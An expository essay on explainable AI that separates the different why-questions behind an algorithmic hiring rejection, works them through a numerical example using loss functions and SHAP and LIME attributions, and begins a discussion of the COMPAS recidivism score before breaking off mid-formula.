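# The different why-questions about a single algorithmic decision

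## What is being asked when someone asks why an algorithm rejected them

Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning systems to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to, how to treat a patient and how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The people affected often cannot see how the system reached its result, and in many cases neither can the people who run it. Researchers in explainable AI build methods for explaining the results to both groups. In *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2019) argued that "why did it decide this?" is several questions, and that a true answer to one of them can leave the others open. Much of the work in explainable AI treats it as a single question.

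Kasirzadeh's example is a job applicant. Nora, a competent candidate, applies to company X, and an algorithm that sifts the applications turns her down. She wants to know why. A story that merely makes sense of the event will not do for her; the answer has to be true, whether empirically or mathematically. Five different questions can stand behind hers:

1. The causal question: which of the features that stand for Nora caused the rejection?
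2. The correlational question: which features go along with a rejection like hers?
3. The statistical question: which statistical assumptions, and which choice of what to optimise in training, helped to produce the decision?
4. The data-set question: what part did the particular training data play?
5. The representation question: which measurable features of Nora enter the decision at all?

A feature is a measured property of a person that the model takes as input, such as age or years in the last job. According to Kasirzadeh, the explanation methods of the time dealt mostly with the causal and correlational questions. Someone who wanted to know about the training data or the choice of features would have received an answer to a different question.

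### From past employees to a rejection

Kasirzadeh assumes that the company uses supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples already labelled with the right answer. Suppose the company finds staff turnover expensive, and so counts someone who stays a long time as a good employee. It gathers records of past employees, each listing the person's features and a label, which is how long they stayed. Length of stay is the target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict.

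Training starts from a formula full of adjustable numbers. In a neural network, the kind of model Kasirzadeh has in mind, these are weights on the connections between layers of simple units. The algorithm predicts a length of stay for each past employee, compares the prediction with the label, and shifts the weights a little so that the total error shrinks. It does this over and over. What counts as total error is itself a choice, and the formula for it is the loss function. One common loss function is the mean squared error:

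$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\hat{f}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here n is the number of records, x_i stands for the features of the i-th employee, y_i is how long that employee stayed, and f̂(x_i) is the model's prediction. Because the errors are squared, one prediction that misses by four years adds as much to the total as sixteen that miss by one year each, so training allows many small errors to avoid a large one.

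When the adjusting stops, the company has a trained model. The model takes Nora's features and outputs a predicted length of stay, which falls below the company's threshold.

The representation question concerns a choice made before any learning happens. Somebody decided to describe each applicant as a row with certain columns, and anything without a column cannot affect the result. Kasirzadeh gives the example of dignity, which an institution might consider relevant to hiring but refuse to measure on a scale. The data-set question concerns which people get rows. A company knows the length of stay only for people it hired, so the applicants it rejected are usually missing from the records, and Nora may be more like them than like the people it hired.

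The statistical question is about training. It covers the decision to predict length of stay, the choice of loss function, and the assumption that a pattern across many past employees is a fair guide to the next applicant. Kasirzadeh compares this with insurance. One customer's premium depends on the past claims of a whole population, and the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages over many independent cases settle near their expected value, partly explains that premium. The theorem holds for the pool and not for any one member, and Kasirzadeh considers it hard to say why a pattern in a group should justify a decision about an individual.

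The causal and correlational questions can be answered only once the model is finished. Answering the causal question means keeping the model fixed, changing an entry in Nora's row and checking whether the result changes. Answering the correlational question requires looking across many decisions for features that tend to occur with rejection. A feature can be correlated with rejection even if the model gives it no weight.

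The word "cause" can mean two things here. A feature is a cause in the model if changing its input value changes the output. It is a cause in the world if changing it would alter how long Nora would really stay, or would alter her other features. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, makes a similar distinction between questions about the causal structure of the world, such as "Why are most successful applicants male?", and questions about the model, such as those about feature weights.

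Kasirzadeh's list has no separate question about the threshold, although the company could have let Nora through by changing only that. The threshold fits best under the statistical question, because setting it is another choice about how to use other people's records to reach a decision about her.

### Why one rejection allows several why-questions

Kasirzadeh treats an explanation as a response to a why-question, citing the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. In 1966, Bromberger gave such questions the standard form "Why is it the case that P?", where P is a statement. He called P the presupposition of the question. If the company misplaced Nora's application and the model never scored it, her question has a false presupposition, and the right response is to correct her.

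This form is too coarse. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, showed why with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone may be asking why Adam ate it, why he chose the apple, or why he ate it at all. "Because he was hungry" is a decent reply if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve, but a poor one if the alternative was some other fruit in the garden. Yet P is the same statement in each case. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the point to software, noting that people naturally ask why a system did one thing rather than another, and sometimes leave the "rather than" unsaid.

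Van Fraassen therefore builds a why-question out of three parts. The topic is the fact that someone asks about. The contrast class is a set of alternatives of which only the topic is true. The relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as a reason, and he illustrates it with a porch light. A father asks his teenage son why the light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The answer is true but impudent, because the father wanted to hear something like "we are expecting company". But if they had been rewiring the house and the father feared he had caused a short circuit, the same answer would have been what he needed. A company that told Nora her weighted features gave a number below the threshold would, like the son, be giving a true answer but not the kind of reason she wanted.

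The answer to Nora's question depends on whom she is compared with. Kasirzadeh imagines another applicant, Aron, who was accepted with a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his earlier job. The model rejected Nora rather than Aron because her previous jobs were shorter. If she is instead compared with accepted applicants whose job histories were as short as hers, that fact is still true but doesn't explain why the model rejected her and not them. Van Fraassen gives a similar example of a mayor with paresis, a disease that develops in only some people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why the mayor developed paresis and his brothers did not, but not why he developed it and the other members of his country club did not, if they all had syphilis too.

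Even when the question is specifically why the algorithm rejected someone rather than accepted them, there is rarely just one true answer. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) points out that there is no end to the different hypothetical inputs one could produce that would have changed the same decision.

Kasirzadeh's five questions can all share one contrast, though: the model rejected Nora rather than accepting her. They differ in the relevance relation, and the easiest way to see this is to look at what an answer varies and what it leaves alone. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician puts a death on the road down to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and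 imagines a clearer view. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and imagines better brakes. For Nora the division looks like this:

| Question | What counts as relevant | What the answer takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The values in Nora's own row | The trained model and the threshold |
| Correlational | Features that often accompany rejection across many applicants | The decisions as they fell; nothing varies |
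| Statistical | The target variable, the loss function, the assumptions behind them | Nora's features and the past employees in the records |
| Data-set | Which records the training set contains | Nora's features, the target variable and the loss function |
| Representation | Which properties become columns, and how the company measures them | Nora herself, and the people behind the records |

Van Fraassen concludes from the car crash that such answers cannot, in a certain sense, be combined, since nobody can hold the brakes fixed and vary them at the same time. Kasirzadeh calls the different explanations complementary. The two views are compatible, because the brakes and the shrubbery may both have mattered. Both help us see that a company answering the causal question has already taken its own model for granted, when the model may be what Nora is asking about.

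Van Fraassen lets context set the relevance relation, but context can choose only among factors that the accepted science already counts as relevant, so not just anything can be an answer. This limit is unusually firm for an algorithm. Changing the records, the target variable, the loss function, the columns or the entries in Nora's row can change the output, and anyone with full access to the system can check whether it does.

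The correlational question fits this picture least well, because a feature can accompany rejection without causing it. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men. Each department admitted both at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Janet's being a woman looks like a reason for her rejection until we learn that she applied to the history department, after which her sex makes no further difference to the probability. Probability theorists say that the department "screens off" her sex. Further facts can make a correlational answer to Nora irrelevant in the same way, and she could not tell from the answer itself whether they would.

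Some philosophers doubt that contrasts add anything to Bromberger's form. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (Temple 1988) argues that the two approaches, properly understood, give equivalent readings. The dispute makes little difference to Nora, because in either notation somebody has to spell out the alternative she has in mind before anyone can answer her.

### The 2021 version

*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) returns to Nora's case and reorders the questions by stage of the system: the training data, the learning process, the algorithm's way of reasoning (its loss function and similar settings), the representation of Nora, and the features on which the prediction depends. The last stage combines the causal and correlational questions. The learning process is now a separate stage, which includes the question of what the result would have been if the algorithm had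 learned differently, for instance without labels.

The answers fall into six kinds. Three are feature-based: correlational explanations, causal and counterfactual explanations, and explanations by example, such as pointing to Aron. The other three explain the algorithm's design, covering its mathematics and optimisation, its representation, and its training data. Kasirzadeh gives the design explanations some priority, arguing that there are no relations between features and outcomes to describe until someone has settled what the algorithm learns from, how it draws inferences and how it measures its target.

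Counterfactual explanations state how the input would have had to differ for the decision to differ. Kasirzadeh grouped them with examples in the 2019 paper and with causes in the 2021 paper. The change makes sense because "With two more years in your last job you would have passed" describes a change to Nora's own row, and it could be true even if there were no other applicants.

Training data gained the most prominence in the 2021 revision of Kasirzadeh's hierarchy of explanations, which made it a separate kind of explanation. The 2019 hierarchy ran from representation through statistics to correlations, causes and examples, and it included a question about training data but no level for it. An algorithm trained only on applicants under 24 learns different patterns from one also trained on older applicants, and training on more culturally and demographically diverse records could change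 the prediction for Nora.

Kasirzadeh also finds two sorts of value judgement in the data. One concerns whom to include in the records and how to gather them. The other comes from what philosophers of science call inductive risk. No evidence makes a prediction certain, so anyone who accepts a prediction risks being wrong, and there are different kinds of error. A hiring model may reject someone who would have stayed for years, or accept someone who leaves after a month. For Kasirzadeh, how much each mistake matters is more an ethical and political question than a question of accuracy.

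### How much of this Nora should get

Kasirzadeh distinguishes a minimalist conception of explanation, which offers what a particular group of people can understand, from a maximalist one, which adds the technical and mathematical processes behind the decision. Kasirzadeh favours the maximalist conception for hiring, criminal justice and similar uses, mainly because researchers want explanations to build trust, make algorithms accountable and let people argue about whether a given use is justified. If Nora learns that she was rejected because her previous jobs were short, she still cannot judge whether the company should be predicting length of stay, or whether its records are a reliable guide to people like her.

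A credit card applicant might be told that the application would have succeeded with John's age and salary. That explanation is easy to understand, but Kasirzadeh warns that if explanations stop at this level, private companies may be able to hide factors that are closer to the main reasons. It is also easier to shorten a full explanation than to expand a thin one.

A more recent mathematical result partly supports the maximalist. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) requires only that an explanation of a single decision reveal something about the model's decision rule that the prediction alone does not. Several common methods fail even this test if the recipient can assume little or nothing about the rule, but they pass once the recipient knows, for example, that the model is a shallow decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests). Since that is a fact about the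 model's design, Nora may need part of a design explanation before she can learn anything from a feature-based answer.

Kasirzadeh does not ask for all this in every case. Sorting pictures of dogs by breed for entertainment hardly needs an explanation of the loss function, and the 2019 paper makes a similar exception for pictures of cats. Both papers also allow that, for some decisions, a partial explanation may be enough for a particular person's purpose.

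The harder objection is that Nora could not use most of what the maximalist would give her. Kasirzadeh concedes that a layperson might not understand the structural and statistical explanations, but replies that they are still reasons for the decision. Evidence on what people ask for supports the objection. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and concludes that explanations built for formal fidelity to the computation aim at the wrong kind of comprehension. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) draws on Tim Miller's psychologically informed work, which holds that people want a few selected causes, prefer them in contrast to some alternative, and find bare statistical generalisations unsatisfying. Yao adds that counting the why-questions an explanation answers is not enough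 to measure its quality, which counts against handing over everything.

This objection is strong when applied to the mathematics but much weaker when applied to the subject matter. Nora can understand "we turn down people we predict will leave early" or "our records cover only people we once hired" without knowing what a gradient is. Those statements answer, or at least begin to answer, the statistical and data-set questions in plain language. Users' failure to ask about a target variable also shows little if nobody has told them there is one.

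Yao's own proposal suggests how to divide the rest. It treats causes as places where someone could intervene to change the outcome, and sorts explanations by the change they would allow. (It is disputed whether every answer to Nora is then causal.) Nora can perhaps change some of her own features or contest a wrong entry, but she cannot retrain the model. The company can choose another target variable, and a regulator might be able to make it do so. On this reading, the maximalist demand is that every answer should be available to someone who can act on it, which is more modest and more plausible than requiring Nora to read them all.

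The person who was rejected depends on other people being curious enough to investigate. The European Union's 2021 proposal for rules on AI, as Yao describes it, required technical documentation for high-risk systems, including an account of what the system is designed to optimise for. That account would answer much of the statistical question, but it would be in a file written for regulators.

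## A rejected job applicant: five answers worked out in numbers

Each of Nora's five questions has an exact answer once her case includes numbers, even invented ones. Suppose company X trains its model on ten former employees and gives it one feature, whether the person's previous job was short (under 24 months) or long. The target variable is still length of stay in years, and the company recommends hiring anyone with a predicted stay of 3 years or more.

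| Previous job | Years each employee stayed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0, 1, 4, 4, 5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Long | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |

The model has one feature with two values, so it learns only two predictions, and training on squared error sets each to the mean of its group. Nora's last job lasted 22 months, which counts as short, so the model predicts 2.8 years and rejects her. Her prediction is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, below the threshold.

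### Nora's row and the other applicants' rows

We can answer the causal question by changing Nora's entry from "short" to "long" while keeping the model as it is. The prediction rises to 5 years and the company hires her. There is no other column to change, so job length is the only cause in the model. Telling Nora that two more months in her last job would have been enough is a counterfactual explanation.

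Answering the correlational question requires data on other applicants. Suppose twenty people, including Nora, apply in the same round, ten with short previous jobs and ten with long ones. The model rejects only the ten with short jobs. Eight of those ten, including Nora, have a career gap, and so do two of the ten with long jobs. The model therefore rejects 80% of applicants with a gap and 20% of those without one, so the correlation between gaps and rejection is 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

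Yet the model does not take gaps as an input. It rejects everyone with a short previous job, whether or not they have a gap, so job length screens off the gap, just as the choice of department screened off the applicant's sex in van Fraassen's university example. Someone who saw only the outcomes could easily conclude that company X marks people down for gaps, because people with gaps are rejected four times as often. That difference may matter a great deal to a regulator, but deleting the gap from Nora's application would not help her.

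The gap could still be part of the reason she has no job. Suppose that after a year out of work she took the first contract anyone offered, and it ended after 22 months. Without the gap she would have had a longer job, and the model would have accepted her. The gap then contributed to the rejection by affecting how long her job lasted, even though the gap itself has no effect within the model. The correlation of 0.6 doesn't show whether this happened, because it would be the same if an illness had led to both the gap and the short job, or if the short job had come first and led to the gap.

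### Where the 2.8 comes from

The statistical question concerns the choices that turned five records into a prediction of 2.8 years. The company minimised squared error, which for the short-job group totals 18.8 with a prediction of 2.8 and 26 with a prediction of 4. If it had minimised absolute error, which counts a miss of four years as four times a miss of one year, the totals would have been 9.2 for 2.8 and 8 for 4. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 2.8, and minimising absolute error gives the median, 4. With absolute error, the model would predict 4 years for Nora, and the company would hire her on the same records and the same feature.

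For people with long previous jobs, the choice of loss function makes no difference, since their mean and median are both 5. It matters for Nora because two people in her group left very early and pull the mean down. Neither loss function is correct in general. If the company wants to know how many years of work it would get in total from a hundred people like Nora, the mean is the right figure. If it wants to know whether a person like Nora will probably last three years, the records suggest so, because three of the five people in her group did.

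Five records are also not many, and statisticians often pull the mean of a small group towards the overall mean, here 3.9 years. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the squared error, k(m − 3.9)², where m is the prediction and k sets the strength of the pull. The best prediction for the short-job group is then

$$\frac{14+3.9k}{5+k}$$

The 14 is the total number of years the five employees stayed, and k is like the number of imaginary extra employees who each stayed 3.9 years. With k = 1 the model predicts 2.98 years and still rejects Nora, but with k = 2 it predicts 3.11 years and accepts her. An analyst could defend either value, and would probably choose between them without thinking of any particular applicant.

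Removing one record at a time and retraining answers the data-set question here. (For models too large to retrain so often, influence functions estimate the effect.) Without the employee who stayed 0 years, the mean of the short-job group is 3.5. Without the one who stayed 1 year, it is 3.25. Removing either record gets Nora hired, while removing any of the other three from her group lowers the prediction. Given the rest of the data, each of the two early leavers' records was necessary for her rejection, so no single record led to it.

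Missing records could matter as much. If the data had included one more employee who had a short previous job and stayed 4 years, the mean would have been exactly 3 and Nora would have passed. Company X may have rejected such an applicant years ago.

The data-set answer also depends on the loss function. Under absolute error the company hires Nora, and removing the 0 or the 1 leaves the median at 4. Removing one of the 4s or the 5 makes the two middle records 1 and 4. The median is then 2.5, by the usual convention of taking the halfway point, and the company rejects her. The result now depends on the three people who stayed, whereas under squared error it depended on the early leavers.

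For the representation question, we can move the line between "short" and "long" from 24 months to 18. If none of the ten former employees had a previous job lasting between 18 and 24 months, each stays in the same group, the means remain 2.8 and 5, and the total error on the training records does not change. But Nora's 22 months now count as long, so the company hires her. No test on these ten records could favour one line over the other, so whoever picked 24 months decided Nora's case without any evidence about people like her.

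### Dividing the prediction with Shapley values

A real model may have hundreds of features, and analysts rely on software to say how much each contributed. One of the most popular tools is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Here the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the distance between one person's prediction and the average prediction. Feature i receives

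$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features, S is a group of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. Feature i's share is the average change in the prediction when i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) list in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*: the shares add up to the total, two players who always contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never contributes receives nothing, and if two games are added together, the shares add up as well.

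The proof does not specify how to calculate v(S). The model needs a value in every column, so finding the prediction "when only the gap is known" requires filling in a job length. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values take it from all applicants. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values take it only from applicants who share the person's known features.

For Nora, the software would work with two features, job length and gap, although the model doesn't use the gap. The average prediction for the twenty applicants is 3.9, because half of them get 2.8 and half get 5.

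| What is known about Nora | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Short last job | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Career gap | 3.9 | 3.24 |
| Both | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The two columns differ in one cell. The marginal version gives Nora a gap and draws her job length from all twenty applicants, so the average stays at 3.9. The conditional version draws her job length from the ten applicants with gaps, eight of whom had short jobs, so the average is 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.24.

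With two features there are two orders, and each counts for half. The marginal values are

- job length: ½[(2.8 − 3.9) + (2.8 − 3.9)] = −1.1
- gap: ½[(3.9 − 3.9) + (2.8 − 2.8)] = 0

and the conditional values are

- job length: ½[(2.8 − 3.9) + (2.8 − 3.24)] = −0.77
- gap: ½[(3.24 − 3.9) + (2.8 − 2.8)] = −0.33

Both pairs add up to −1.1, which is Nora's prediction minus the average. An applicant with a short job and no gap gets the same prediction as Nora, but that applicant's conditional values are −1.43 for job length and +0.33 for having no gap.

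So the same tool can be used to answer two of Nora's questions, depending on a setting. The marginal values measure causes in the model, so the gap correctly gets zero. The conditional values also reflect correlation. Knowing that someone has a gap lowers the expected prediction by 0.66, and the gap is assigned half of that. If the company sent Nora a chart reading "career gap: −0.33" without saying which version it was, she might reasonably decide to hide the gap next time, which would not help her.

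Even the marginal Shapley value of −1.1 is easy to misread. Changing "short" to "long" moves the prediction by 2.2. The Shapley value is smaller because it compares Nora with the average applicant, and half of the applicants have short jobs. If she were compared only with the ten people the company accepted, her job length would get −2.2. Choosing the comparison group is a way of choosing van Fraassen's contrast class, and software usually has a default group.

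### The argument over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version is the correct one and that other researchers' attempts to "improve" SHAP were mistaken. Their main example resembles Nora's. A model returns its first input and ignores the second, but the two are always equal in the data. Conditional Shapley values give the ignored input half the credit, while marginal values give it none.

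Janzing and colleagues asked only about causes in the model and took no position on causes in the world. To find a cause in the model, one can set an input by hand and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution. The marginal version does this by averaging over that distribution.

The usual objection is that this method fills in each column independently, so it can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of experience. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output for such applicants. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, considers this a real drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction. The problem does not arise in Nora's case, because all four combinations of job length and gap occur among the applicants.

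Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then included body mass index in the explanation although the model had never received it. The marginal version gave body mass index no importance, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with the other features. They point out that the conditional version could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive trait, though a plain correlation analysis can do that too.

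They then tested each version on a loan task. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top features to the average one by one, and tracked the predicted risk of default, which fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But in a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average, so the marginal version was almost bound to do better, and the result is weaker evidence than it looks. It does confirm that an applicant who wants to move the bank's score should ask for marginal values.

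For their biology example, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The model had used one gene from a correlated group and left out the others, and the conditional version gave the others some credit. A different training penalty, which spreads weight over correlated genes, had a similar effect without any change of Shapley version. The choice to spread credit over correlated genes can therefore be made before the explanation, as part of the answer to the statistical question.

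Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. In February 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues wrote that the marginal version had become dominant, that SHAP's authors had come to accept it, and that the most common software packages use it. In the same month, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) described the conditional version as standard and did not consider the marginal one. Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, wrote in September that the choice "is not a settled matter" and that the two versions estimate different quantities. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two coincide only when the features are independent, which features of people rarely are.

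Chen and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, since the two versions compete only if there is one question to answer. Nora wants to know what the model used, and the marginal version is right for that question. The conditional version is more useful to an auditor who suspects that gaps count against people even though no column records them.

Neither version accounts for why Nora's gap and her short job go together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposed a third version that does, based on what would happen to the other features if someone changed one of them in the world. If the gap led to the short job, the gap gets −0.33 and job length −0.77, as in the conditional version. If an illness led to both, changing the gap would not change the job's length, so the gap gets 0 and job length −1.1, as in the marginal version. An asymmetric variant reveals features only in causal order.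 If the gap led to the short job, this variant gives the gap −0.66 and job length −0.44. These values come closest to the history Nora might tell about herself, but the company can compute them only if it knows that history.

A more radical criticism applies to both the marginal and conditional versions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, only a change in the first can alter the output. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0, and the second's is 0.25. Learning the first feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is learned before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after, so the two effects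 cancel out.

Since the two features are independent here, switching between the marginal and conditional versions would not help. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the problem is v(S) itself and propose a replacement based on whether a set of known features guarantees the prediction. Defenders of SHAP could rightly answer that it correctly measures distance from the average. A feature can therefore have a marginal Shapley value of zero and still affect the model's output. Nora's model is too simple for this to happen, but with more features it is safer to test directly by changing an entry and rerunning the model.

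We also don't know how much any version helps the people who use it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions to 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, across 3,735 case reviews. No version made their decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Several made them more confident. The conditional version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the marginal version's 11% increase was within the margin of error. The participants were judging other people's cases, so we can't tell from the study how Nora would react to her own.

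### Is changing an input correlational?

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is more direct than SHAP. It makes many altered copies of a person's row, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In Nora's case a linear formula fits perfectly, with a short job lowering the prediction by 2.2 and a gap changing nothing.

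Kasirzadeh classifies this method as correlational explanation, describing it as "tweaking the input features" and tracing what they contribute to the output. That is odd, because changing an input and observing the output is an experiment on the model. We also answered the causal question by changing an entry.

LIME fits its regression to rows that the software itself produced by altering inputs independently, much as a drug trial assigns patients to treatments by lot. An association between input and output in these rows therefore has no hidden common cause. In Nora's example, gaps and rejection have a correlation of 0.6 among the real applicants, but LIME gives the gap a coefficient of 0, which would be the wrong answer to the correlational question. The label "correlational" still has some basis, because regression coefficients describe which things vary together. Sarpong and Commey similarly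 hold that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about.

Kasirzadeh reserves "causal" for methods that model causal relations among the data, and Sarpong and Commey are thinking of interventions on a feature outside the computer. Both views concern causes in the world, and in that sense they are right about LIME, which cannot show whether Nora's gap shortened her job. But LIME and marginal SHAP do find causes in the model. Conditional SHAP is largely correlational, so a tool's name is a poor guide to the question it answers.

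### Why methods disagree about one decision

Nora could now receive three different numbers for her short job: −2.2 from LIME, −1.1 from marginal SHAP and −0.77 from conditional SHAP. None of them contains a mistake. With larger models, the methods also rank the features differently. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) write in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that there is no consensus on what makes an attribution correct.

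*GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement to two sources. Features can be correlated, as with Nora's gap, or they can interact, so that the effect of one depends on another and methods split the joint effect differently. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as useful information. On a German credit dataset, two forms of SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for the loan's length and amount, but for some ranges of some features their attributions differed in size or even direction. *XALIGN* recommends that analysts examine those ranges more closely before acting on a prediction.

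Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this case by applying SHAP to different models that make identical predictions. If all five former employees with short previous jobs had gaps and the other five had none, a model that used only the gap would fit the records exactly as well as the real one, and it would also predict 2.8 for Nora. Marginal SHAP would then attribute the whole −1.1 to her gap. Both explanations would be right about their own model, and the records would give no basis for deciding which model the company should have used.

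The way a feature is represented can also change how important it appears in an explanation, even when the decision stays the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) left a trained model unchanged and grouped ages into twelve ranges. For one person in their US census data, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth.

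Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested the same idea with better controls. Patel trained a model to predict which people earn more than $50,000 and explained the same 120 cases before and after replacing each age with the midpoint of a range. Depending on how wide the ranges were, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had a large change in the SHAP value for age but the same predicted class.

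However, Patel found that the order of the features hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the drop that Hwang and colleagues describe. The two studies used different data and different kinds of model. Hwang and colleagues also chose one person as an illustration, although they report that age often fell three to five places when it had ranked first. For now, it seems safe to say that grouping changes the size of a SHAP value and that its effect on the ranking varies.

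Patel also compared repeated runs of each method, because SHAP and LIME both draw random samples and give slightly different answers each time they run on the same case. Grouping changed SHAP's answers by more than this noise in all six conditions that Patel had chosen in advance. It changed LIME's answers by more than the noise in only two, so in the other four an analyst could not have distinguished the effect of grouping from the variation between runs.

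Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever supplies an explanation should state what the recipient may conclude from it. Their example is a doctor with a 43-year-old patient, whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a model of heart disease. On a chart of many patients, the SHAP values for age are higher for older people, so the doctor may infer that this patient's predicted risk would also rise with age. In one of their cases it falls, because increasing the patient's age also changes the SHAP values of the other features. The inference is safe only if the model adds up separate effects for each feature, at least for similar patients, and their card shows whether it does. A card for Nora could be short, but it would have to say that the figures compare her with all twenty applicants, including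 herself, that career gaps are not an input to the model, and that the figures describe the model, not her prospects of staying in a job.

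## A defendant's risk score: which traits go with a high score

Company X could answer Nora's causal question by changing an entry in her row and running the model again. A defendant who wants to know why a court's software rated him high risk usually can't get anyone to do that, because the vendor keeps the formula secret. Journalists and researchers usually can't either, but they can obtain thousands of scores and the public records of the people who received them, and look for traits that go with a high score. The best-known analyses of this kind concern COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells to American courts and jails.

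### The score and its inputs

The COMPAS scale at issue here, one of many, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence within two years. The software calculates a raw score, compares it with the scores of a local population, and reports a number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The tool is still in use. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) describes a New Mexico jail that assesses people with it within 72 hours of admission, and notes that the company has published which variables enter each scale but not their weights.

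The questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the items assess a person's needs. Critics have often written as if all 137 items fed the risk score, which equivant calls an error. Much of the disagreement is about how to count inputs, since one input can summarise a dozen questions. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the general score combines the defendant's current age and age at first arrest with three subscales, which cover criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse.

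Race is not among these inputs. Since there is no race entry that someone could change to alter the score, race is not a cause in the model. It could still be correlated with the score through a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature because the two are correlated. One question in the work and education subscale asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues regard this question as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status, which is correlated with race in the United States.

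### ProPublica's analysis

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk".

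The data included the full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. Among those who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) had received a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

Northpointe replied with different statistics from the same records. Of the defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of the black ones and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend, so the score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Neither side had miscounted. ProPublica started from people who did not reoffend and asked how many had received a higher-risk score, while Northpointe started from people with such a score and asked how many reoffended. Simple algebra connects the two:

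$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

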